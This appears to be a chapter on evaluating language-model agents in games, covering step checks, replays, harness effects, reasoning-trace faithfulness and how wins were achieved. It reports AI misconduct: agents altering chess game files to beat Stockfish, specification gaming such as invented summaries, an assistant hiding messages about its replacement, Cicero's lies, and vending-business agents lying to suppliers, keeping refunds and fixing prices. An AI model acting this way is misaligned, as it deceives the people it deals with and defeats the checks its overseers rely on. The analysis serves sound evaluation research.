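A score for each move shows where play went wrong but not which part of the thinking failed. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) broke each decision into two or three questions whose answers a program can check. In Surround, one of the eight games, two players steer growing lines and try to make each other crash. Before moving, the model must report what is in the four neighbouring squares, list the open moves, and say whether they lead to a path of at least ten empty squares. Across the eight games, GPT-4o's answers averaged only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

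Lin and colleagues wanted these scores because a model can produce nonsensical reasoning and still choose the right action. In Surround, a player usually has at most three open squares to choose from. If there are three and two are safe, a model that misreads the board completely and picks one at random will survive the turn two times in three. Such lucky moves can raise its win rate, but the checks on the earlier steps show that it misread the board. A model can also reason well for most of a game and lose through one mistake.

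The prompts also include strategy advice and steps to follow, so the scores measure how well a model plays with that help. Lin's team gave reasoning models looser instructions because too much structure could limit them.

A correct step may also have no influence on the move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined models' internal activations during three kinds of hidden-information game. The activations often contained accurate information about the game, but the models didn't use it reliably when they chose an action, even though the only remaining step was to compare the expected payoffs of two actions using a payoff table in the prompt. The gap between GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs and actions nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. GPT-4's mistakes in *GTBENCH* look outwardly similar, since it often made a reasonable plan and then chose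 a move that didn't carry it out.

Scores for steps can also correlate strongly with winning just because of a game's rules. In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 12 models play three games in which a side that exceeded its budget forfeited the match. The share of turns in which a model overspent had a correlation of −0.95 with its win rate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that managing resources well is closely tied to success, but the forfeits automatically lowered the win rates of models that overspent.

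Qwen-Plus overspent in about half of its turns and won 25.6 percent of its matches. If each overspent turn caused one loss, it won about half of the remaining matches, so its strategy may have been much better than one would guess from its win rate. Replaying the matches with a program that trims its plans to fit the budget would test this.

### Replaying from one position

Replaying a whole game with one thing changed is hard to interpret because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, later play may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. The alternative is to restore the game to a chosen moment, including hidden cards and every player's memory, and change one thing there.

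Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, call their version of this Critical State Analysis. They replay a single phase of a Diplomacy game 30 to 120 times, which takes about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would. (The paper also compares 13 models, but on full games. The replays used fewer.)

In one set of replays, Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by building a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then telling the model playing Turkey to win them over. The methods were reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, and a fake administrator's command to obey. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials per method, and Mistral Small played the other six powers. They counted a success when another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

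The fake command succeeded 31 percent of the time and lying 11 percent, while reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. The fake command also improved relations more than twice as much as the best of the other methods. Since the position and the listeners stayed the same, the method probably explains the difference. GPT-4.1 mini persuaded almost no one without the fake command, so the other powers were not going to relent on their own. But the result applies to one invented position and one fairly weak listener, and it measures how the powers rated Turkey, not whether Turkey survived.

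#### When a fix works for another reason

Duffy and colleagues used a second set of replays to study failed orders. They had Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, play all seven powers and changed its prompt in three ways. They added a short list of possible moves, explained support orders (in which one unit backs another's attack) with 12 examples, and removed the record of earlier orders, which models tended to imitate. Each change raised the share of orders that succeeded, and all three together raised it most.

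The second change shows that a fix can help without confirming the suspected cause of a failure. In the replays, the added text helped Devstral Small, but most of the improvement came from ordinary moves. Support orders, which models rarely used and often got wrong, succeeded about as often as before. This contradicts the most natural explanation for the improvement, that the model now understood support orders.

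Changing several things at once makes the reason for a loss even harder to find. In full games, the same team rewrote the prompt to make models less passive, and Devstral Small's wins as France rose from three in ten to nine in ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. But the new prompt combined aggressive language, an instruction to name the supply centres the model would capture, and more examples of support orders. The model may have been losing because it was passive, or because it had seen too few examples.

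The team also suspected that OpenAI's o3 was scoring lower than it could because it avoided taking territory from its allies. To test this, they played the benchmark without negotiation. On a score that combines survival, supply centres and early victory, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 (p = 0.021). Working back from the two p-values, this increase of 2.45 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so luck could easily explain it. The test therefore doesn't establish that negotiation was holding o3 back, even though only the second lead is statistically significant.

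#### Deciding that a step was responsible

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a rule for finding the step that caused a failure. A model proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the program reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success.

In a game that involves luck, this rule would blame most moves for the loss. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of winning from some position, whatever it does next, then five corrections have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one winning rerun (1 − 0.7⁵). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a method better suited to games. It resamples the step from the same agent and measures how much the distribution of results shifts. This takes many more reruns, but one lucky win is not enough to blame a move.

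#### A replay with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent is playing the Seer in Werewolf. On the first day it announces its role, the werewolves kill it that night, and the villagers lose. Someone reading the transcript concludes that the announcement caused the loss.

The evaluator restores the game to the moment before the speech, with the same roles and memories, and plays it to the end 100 times under each of four conditions.

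| What the Seer does (invented data) | Villagers' wins in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Speaks freely | 38 |
| Gives the original speech | 34 |
| Gives the original speech in other words, announcement included | 35 |
| Gives the original speech without the announcement | 52 |

The third condition tests whether editing a speech affects the result by itself, and it doesn't seem to. Leaving out the announcement raises the villagers' win rate by 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 31, so the announcement does make a loss more likely.

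Stopping the agent from announcing its role would raise the villagers' wins in this position by 14 points, from 38 to 52. The gain is smaller than 18 points because the agent announced its role in only 80 of the 100 replays when it spoke freely.

It is still uncertain whether the announcement caused the original loss. The villagers lose 66 of 100 games with the original speech and would lose 48 without the announcement, so the announcement must account for at least 18 of the 66 losses. It could account for as many as 52, if the villagers lose with it every game that they would win without it. The chance that omitting the announcement would have prevented this loss is therefore between 27 percent (18 ÷ 66) and 79 percent (52 ÷ 66), even before allowing for sampling error.

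The comparison can be misleading without the free-speaking condition. Moments picked because they went badly will often go better on a second try even if nothing changes, as with the nuclear replays described earlier.

One position also can't show that announcing is a bad habit in general. To test that, the evaluator would have to replay the first day of, say, 30 games drawn at random from all the games in which the agent was the Seer, including games it won. An evaluator who tests many moves in one game should expect some false positives. Out of 40 harmless moves, about two will appear to matter at the 95 percent confidence level.

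### Changing the harness

If the same error recurs across many positions, the cause may be the harness, the software around the model. An evaluator can test this by running the same model in a different harness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses on software and office tasks. The tasks aren't games, but the harnesses have the same job of showing the model its situation and carrying out its actions. Two of the models scored as follows on a set of 45 programming tasks:

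| Average score | Codex CLI harness | OpenCode harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |

Switching from Codex CLI to OpenCode lowers DeepSeek's score by 4 points and raises MiniMax's by 32, which reverses their order. The share of failures caused by the harness therefore depends on the model.

The harness mattered even more for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a test of work spread over several days. Kimi scored 70.4 with OpenCode and 58.7 with DeepAgents, but only about 12 with either Codex CLI or Pi CLI. Someone who had used only Pi CLI would probably have concluded that Kimi couldn't do the work. A check for crashes wouldn't have exposed the problem, since all of the Codex CLI runs and 99 percent of the Pi CLI runs ended normally.

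Zhang and colleagues searched the records for an explanation and found that in some runs, Kimi stated an action in its reasoning but included no action in its response. This happened in 40.5 percent of runs with Pi CLI and 6.75 percent with Codex CLI, and never with the two harnesses that scored well. But within each of the two weak harnesses, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others. Missing actions therefore can't explain much of a gap of more than 45 points, and the main cause remains unknown.

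Replacing a whole harness shows that something in it matters but not which part, because harnesses differ in their prompts, memory, tools and error handling all at once. The next step is to change one part at a time. *AutoHarness* did this in games by adding only a legal-move checker and leaving the model unchanged. An evaluator with a limited budget could start with two models and two harnesses on the same deals or starting positions, then test the parts of whichever harness makes the larger difference separately.

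### Whether the reasoning trace explains the move

All these methods take work. Many models write out their reasoning before they move, and if that text gave the real reasons for the move, an evaluator could read it instead.

*GENSTRAT* used a language model to score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves on how far it considered the opponent, how well it used the player's own hidden cards, and how far it planned ahead. Each score ran from 0 to 3. For planning, 0 meant no thought about later turns and 3 meant at least two "if this, then that" branches.

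Reasoning that matched the demands of the game was associated with better results. In the third of games where private information mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about it was associated with 1.15 more chips than it was in the other games (standard error 0.38). For planning, the same comparison gave a difference of 0.93 chips in the games where later play mattered most (standard error 0.34). Reasoning about the opponent showed no such pattern. All three results held when four judges from three model families rescored 869 of the traces.

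Agreement between judges makes the scores more believable, but it can't show that the reasoning caused the player to win chips. The researchers call their findings associations and note that these could mislead, for example because a trace that discusses the player's hand often comes from a move where the hand decides the outcome. The results also depend on how one measures a game's demands. Neither link was statistically significant with the researchers' earlier set of measures.

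A separate experiment changed the amount of reasoning directly. Four model families played the same deals at low and high effort, and each won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it is based on three games. This is better evidence of cause, but it concerns the effect of more reasoning in general, not of any particular kind.

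Understanding an opponent may still be useful, despite the result about opponents. Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so the models had almost nothing to base their guesses on. When the researchers put a programmed opponent's full strategy in the prompt, margins rose by 0.72 chips a game.

#### Experiments on stated reasoning

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes a weaker kind of faithfulness, which can be judged by reading traces, from a stronger kind, which can be tested only by changing them. For example, if a system writes a plan before it steers a car, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the plan should make the car turn right. If the car continues straight, the plan wasn't controlling it.

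*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) applies this idea to language models by inserting errors into their reasoning and checking whether the errors carry through to the answer. According to its full title, how much the reasoning matters depends on the task's difficulty.

Such tests need a control. *Why2Speak* (August 2026) tested models that decide whether to join a conversation and found that disrupting the format of their reasoning was enough to change some decisions. Counting changed decisions therefore greatly overstated how much the content of the reasoning mattered. A comparison of partial reasoning with neutral filler text showed a modest but statistically reliable effect of the content.

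Also in August, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning that nobody had deliberately provoked. In some cases, a reader could not have predicted what the model did from its reasoning trace. In one, the model followed its background knowledge instead of the user's explicit request, and the reasoning gave no sign of it. The paper also describes another team's test, which asked models both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A model may answer yes to both, which suggests that it settled on yes first and found the argument afterwards.

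The clearest measure of how often models disclose what they relied on comes from 2025, when researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt and checked whether models that used it said so. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning disclosed the hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The tests used planted hints in question-and-answer tasks, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the reasons in a game transcript are false.

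#### How far to trust a trace

The best argument for using traces is that models can't do some hard tasks without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews evidence on both sides, cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Working out a long sequence of captures in chess is probably such a task. Traces can also reveal things that moves alone wouldn't. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) mentions an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reported, based on the traces of a large group of agents, that the agents were coordinating and recruiting each other for risky experiments.

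However, the same review cites work showing that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so the later text looks like deliberation but doesn't change the answer. The title of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also indicates that a model can reach the right answer to a school maths problem through invalid steps.

These objections matter less when a trace states a fact about the game, because the evaluator can compare it with the record. If a poker agent writes that its two cards share a suit when they don't, it has made an error, whether or not the error led to the raise. The evaluator can't check a stated motive this way. If a Diplomacy agent writes that it attacked Italy because Italy broke a promise, that explanation is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

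*Position* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which the evaluator changes the factor that the agent called decisive in its trace and sees whether the choice changes. Here, the evaluator would restore the game to just before the attack and edit the history so that Italy kept its promise. If the agent attacks just as often, the broken promise wasn't the reason. If it attacks less often, the broken promise affected the choice, though possibly not through the written reasoning. To test the written reasoning itself, the evaluator would leave the history unchanged and replace the sentence about the promise, using neutral filler as the control.

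### Recovering a strategy from moves alone

Some providers hide their models' reasoning, and people don't produce reasoning traces, so *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, from February 2026, used only moves. It drew on the comparison described earlier, in which people and models played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 programs for 300 rounds a game. The data include about 129,000 choices by 411 people and 90,000 by each model.

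Win rates followed similar trends for people and the stronger models. Both did well against simple programs and worse against complicated ones, and late in the game they won at similar rates. To see whether they were playing the same way, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. The steps were:

1. Start with a program that gives each of the three moves a probability of one third.
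2. Have the language model propose changes to it.
3. Score each new program on how well it predicts the player's next move in games it wasn't fitted to, and on how simple it is.
4. Keep the good programs and repeat.
5. Among those that predict almost as well as the best, choose the simplest.

The resulting programs for people, Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5.1 all learned from experience which move worked well after each combination of previous moves. They also all tried to predict the opponent's next move, but in different ways. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs counted how often each move followed each of the opponent's previous moves, and the GPT-5.1 program kept an even larger table.

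The difference matters against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Such an opponent plays each move a third of the time, so simple counts don't help predict the next move, but counts that depend on the previous move soon reveal the cycle. The program for people could still learn by trial and error which reply wins after each combination of moves, but this takes longer. That may be why people caught up with the models late in the game.

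The researchers present these programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict moves well without working the way the player does. Other programs predicted nearly as well, and choosing the simplest is partly subjective. The program for people also describes an average of 411 players. If some of them tracked sequences and others didn't, the average could look simpler than the best players' strategies.

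There is some further evidence that the difference is real. When the researchers refitted each program to the other players' data, the program for people predicted the models' moves worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves worse than the program for people did. A more direct test would be to design a new opponent against which the two programs predict different moves, and have people and models play it.

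## Examining how the winning games were won

Cheating that helps an agent win will rarely show up in a sample of its losses. Suppose an agent tampers with 10 games in every 100 and wins 9 of them, and wins 36 of the 90 it plays honestly. Tampering occurs in one win out of five but in only one loss out of 55. Someone who read only the losses would probably never notice the tampering, even though it raised the agent's win rate from 40 to 45 percent.

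An agent can also win through a skill other than the one the game was chosen to test. Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent, is the best-studied example.

### Cicero's victories

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league with five-minute rounds of negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Meta didn't tell the other players that they were facing a program, and nothing they wrote during the games suggested that they suspected it.

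Because Diplomacy depends on alliances, many people took Cicero's success as proof that it was a skilled negotiator. The *Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this reputation in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. This time the players knew that some of their opponents were programs.

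Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. For Cicero, the researchers took the planned orders from its internal records.

To compare players' messages with their moves, Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 passages from earlier games and used them to train a program that extracts the moves a message refers to. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion as successful when a player ordered a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

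Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1 percent of the time. Cicero also did better than people who played the same country. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

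Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to this. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of them could send messages. Copies that could discuss moves gained just 0.2 supply centres over copies that sent random messages from old games (95 percent interval, −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. Messages might matter more against people, but there too Cicero was less persuasive than the human players:

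| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero plays well because it chooses its moves well, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

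Some of the gap in persuasion may come from people's distrust of programs. Players became fairly good at spotting Cicero, and they marked about 5 percent of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2 percent of their messages to each other. (The published rates, 3.7 and 0.6 percent, divide both counts by the total number of messages people sent.) Cicero might have persuaded more people in Meta's games, where nobody knew a program was playing. But the evidence suggests that most of its success came from tactics, so a high score in Diplomacy doesn't establish skill at negotiation.

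### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They designed it to write messages that matched its planned move for that turn, and they filtered out many that contradicted the plan. Andrew Goff, a professional Diplomacy player who worked with the team, told Vice that Cicero plays better when it doesn't lie.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts from Meta's experiment and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany first. They also cite an occasion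 when Cicero went offline for ten minutes and explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but Park and colleagues don't report how often, so the claim that it was *largely* honest could still be true.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero by what it led other players to accept, though the paper acknowledges that Cicero's developers aimed for honesty.

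Cicero's design could have led it to make false promises without planning to deceive. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when made and contradict it by the end of the turn. For later turns, the moves its messages were based on came from a model that imitated human players, not from its planner. The promise to defend England might have arisen this way. But a filter blocked messages that would have weakened Cicero's position, such as those that revealed an attack to its target. So the developers did build in some concealment, even if they tried to prevent outright lies.

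Wongkamjan and colleagues' counts suggest that Cicero broke commitments about half as often per message as people did. But it also sent about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for people. The totals per seat were therefore similar, with 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

Both figures are rough. In a check on about 4,800 messages, the program found 71 percent of the real broken commitments, and only 51 percent of the ones it flagged were real. It also looked only for promises of particular moves, so it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance, which is closer to what Park and colleagues describe. Based on these counts, Cicero seems to have kept promises about single moves at least as well as people did, but the counts don't show how often it built false alliances. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a possible way to search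 for such cases, using a reward model taken from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

The record of a game is better evidence of how it was won than the opponents' opinions. People thought 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the share they suspected in messages from other people. But they caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

### Tampering with a chess game

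In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. The researchers gave each model a scratchpad for its reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), the models always played black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them take other actions. Some cheated by consulting a chess engine or altering the game's files.

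Palisade ran hundreds of trials per model between January 10 and February 13. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of them and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent, as Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) reports. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only when the researchers nudged them with additional prompts, according to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*.

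Only o1-preview won games by cheating, in 6 percent of its trials, according to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. In a table of results, those wins would suggest that a language model could sometimes beat one of the world's best chess programs. Such a surprising result should prompt an evaluator to read the game records. But reading only the records of wins would miss most of the cheating, because o1-preview tried to cheat in about six times as many games as it won that way, and none of DeepSeek R1's attempts led to a win.

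It is less clear what the models thought the task allowed. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to "win against a powerful chess engine" and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position, and Stockfish resigned.

Tampering was arguably a reasonable reading of the prompt. The researchers asked for a win against an opponent that the models couldn't beat honestly and gave them a command line, which models routinely use to edit files. But anyone asked to beat a chess engine would normally understand that changing the position by hand doesn't count. In its scratchpad, o1-preview also distinguished a win from a fair win, so it had not simply mistaken the tampering for ordinary play. The experiment is good evidence that some models will tamper when told to win, but much weaker evidence that they would do so against a clear prohibition.

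In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe the chess test as a single toy setting. They built eight other settings that allowed specification gaming, meaning that a model could score well through an action its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one was missing, and the model could pass the automatic check by inventing a summary of it.

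All the leading 2025 models they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the Claude models the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent.

Telling a model not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. This partly supports the objection to Palisade's prompt, since some models apparently do stop when the instructions are explicit, but vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. Running the chess test with three prompts would show how much vague instructions contribute. The first would tell the model to win, the second would tell it to win by legal chess moves, and the third would also forbid changing the game's files.

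Some of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings also include a control. In one, an email assistant sees a colleague's suggestion to replace it with a better one and can tell the user to ignore the message. The researchers measured how often it did so, then subtracted how often it hid a similar message about replacing the user's Slack assistant. Without this subtraction, a model that tends to dismiss all such messages would appear to be protecting itself.

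### Profits in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created *Vending-Bench* (2025) to see whether an agent could run a simulated vending machine business for a long time without losing track of what it was doing. Some agents lost track, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in its shortest run failed to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and then sent an emergency email complaining that it was still being charged fees.

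Later models earned much more, and Andon Labs began to study how. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The main score is the average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results. Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The Arena prompt used for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, according to a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for that model, titled *Andon Labs*.

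#### Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2 with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". The model also falsely told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got a 40 percent price cut. Claude World, in a summary of Andon Labs' findings, adds that the model quoted competing prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation's data.

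In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement. Claude World reports that all three rivals joined, while TechRadar mentions only one rival and one product, bottled water.

None of this shows how much of the $8,017 came from misconduct. The price agreement contributed nothing, because that score came from the version without rival agents. The refund was worth very little. The supplier's discount could have mattered more, depending on how much the agent bought at the lower price. To measure its effect, an evaluator could return to the negotiation, replace the false claim with a true one, and let the agent continue, as in the replays described earlier.

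#### Later models

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than earlier Claude models but earned less. It still joined price cartels, though less than they did. This fits the idea that misconduct had been raising the earlier models' profits, but the models differ in many ways, so Opus 4.8 may simply have been worse at running the business.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deceptive tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. In an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices.

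Most of these findings are examples without a rate, and a single run contains thousands of messages, so an alarming message may be easy to find. Andon Labs gives one count, from a different set of business simulations that it uses internally, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (95 percent interval, 47 to 91 percent). The behaviour was therefore common in those simulations, but the rate in Vending-Bench could be different.

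#### The July 2026 Arena round

Claude Opus 5 set a record in the single-agent version, averaging $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds.

Opus 5 came second in the July Arena round with about $7,000, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in RuntimeWire, an online publication. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. RuntimeWire nevertheless reported in its headline that Opus 5 had "colluded with rival AI agents to win". Opus 5's record balance came from solo runs, where it had no rival agents to collude with. Evaluators should keep Arena rounds and solo runs apart when they link an agent's conduct to its score.

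TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. A handful of transcripts can't refute that, since a model with a low rate of deception still deceives sometimes, and a contest for profit may produce more deception than most uses of the model.

The winner's conduct is at least as interesting. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost all three of them $1.50. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

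Breaking the agreement pays if customers split evenly between sellers who charge the same price and otherwise all buy from the cheapest. When all three sellers charge $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it earns 64 cents a bottle on all of them, almost three times as much, until the others respond. The transcript is needed to see that Sol proposed an agreement and immediately broke it, because the final balance shows only that it made money. How much breaking the agreement added to Sol's lead is unknown.

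### Permitted bluffing and misconduct

Park and colleagues' definition of deception covers both Cicero and Pluribus, a program that bluffed professional poker players into folding. The definition may be useful for cataloguing what AI systems can do, but it would be a poor way to judge conduct in games because counting bluffs as misconduct would penalise agents for playing well. In the simplified poker hand described earlier, an agent that never bluffed was easier to exploit.

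Whether conduct is permitted depends on the rules of the game, the instructions to the agent, and what the other players have agreed to. An evaluator also has to decide how the conduct affects the claim being tested.

| Conduct | Permitted? | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on a weak hand in poker | Yes, and every player expects it | As part of the agent's style |
| Breaking a promise in Diplomacy | Yes, by the game's rules | Keep the win, but count it against a claim that the agent is honest |
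| Altering the stored position in chess | No, by the rules of chess | Don't count the win, and report the attempt even if it fails |
| Lying to a supplier or fixing prices in a simulated business | Unclear unless the instructions address it | Report the profit and the conduct separately |

A game's rules can permit lies about the game without permitting every kind of lie. Diplomacy players expect others to lie about their armies, but they haven't agreed to be misled about whether they're talking to a person. Cicero's story about its girlfriend is therefore a different kind of deception from a broken alliance.

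Simulated businesses are the hardest to classify, because they imitate a setting with laws and customs but reward only the final balance. An agent that lies after being instructed only to maximise profit has arguably done as it was told. But a person hired to run a real shop would know without being told that a promised refund has to be paid and that competitors generally can't agree on prices. Evaluators who want to know whether the agent follows such norms unprompted can sensibly leave them out of the instructions. Those who want to measure business skill within the law should state the limits and not count profits from breaking them.

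The evaluator should add these categories to the plan written before the first match.

### Which wins to read

An evaluator can combine a search for suspicious wins with a random sample as follows:

1. Search every game, won or lost, for actions that a program can recognise, such as changes to the game's files. Count failed attempts as well as successful ones.
2. Read every win that the agent's known strength makes implausible, along with the wins with the largest margins. Keep these cases out of any estimate of frequency.
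3. Draw a separate random sample from all the wins. If some kind of conduct occurs in at least 5 percent of wins, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including it. For conduct that occurs in 10 percent of wins, 29 are enough.
4. Pair the sampled wins with losses, as described earlier, and label both with the same code book.
5. Where there are only a few long runs, as in Vending-Bench, include all of them. Extract every message to a supplier, customer or rival, and compare its factual claims and promises with the record.
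6. Report the number of games with the conduct and the number in which the agent had an opportunity for it. If agents send very different numbers of messages, give rates per message and per game.
7. Recompute the score without wins that broke the rules. For conduct that the rules permit, leave the score alone and publish the count beside it.

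## How far the results carry

Scores and labelled transcripts describe past games, but people usually want to use them to make predictions. They may want to know how an agent will do in its next hundred games, which of two models to use for a different task, or whether a model that lies to rivals in a game would lie to a customer. Each prediction is further from the test conditions than the last and needs its own evidence.

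### New deals and new opponents

The smallest extrapolation from the results is to new deals of the same game against the same opponents. An ordinary confidence interval measures the uncertainty in this extrapolation if the original deals were random. If the evaluator picked 50 deals because they looked interesting, the interval doesn't apply to ordinary deals.

Generalizing to new opponents is riskier. In *GENSTRAT*, models earned their ratings against each other, and three of them then played fixed programs whose strategies they couldn't see. If ratings carried over perfectly, each extra chip of rating would add one chip to a model's margin against the programs. The estimate was 0.92 chips, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 1.58. Higher-rated models did better, but the estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, which was far weaker than the other two.

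Nobody wrote the opposing programs to beat a particular model. KataGo's losses showed that a good record against such programs doesn't carry over to opponents who study the agent.

### GENSTRAT's test on new games

*GENSTRAT* gives the fullest evidence on whether a ranking carries over to new games. Its program generates two-player card games with hidden hands and betting by randomly combining decks, auctions, betting rounds and rules about what happens next. A number called a seed determines each game, so anyone can regenerate it.

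One game uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips, and pays 3 chips to enter. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. In the final count, a pair of jacks adds 3 points to a hand and every king subtracts 3.

The researchers generated 12,351 candidate games and kept the 2,000 that passed automatic checks. For example, they rejected any game in which one seat won more than 65 percent of decided deals under random play. They then picked 50 games one at a time, always taking the one least like those already chosen. The 50 therefore cover a wide range but aren't a random sample of what the generator produces.

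Five measures of complexity describe each game. The researchers computed them by simulating play between simple programs, without using any language model's results:

- **State space:** how many different situations a player can face.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the best action now depends on what happens later in the deal.
- **Opponent dependence:** how much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent.
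- **Private information:** how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- **Precision:** how much a small departure from the best action costs.

Nine models each played all the others in April and May 2026. Three newer models joined in September and each played three to five opponents. Models played every deal twice, once from each seat. After exclusions, 40,412 matches remained.

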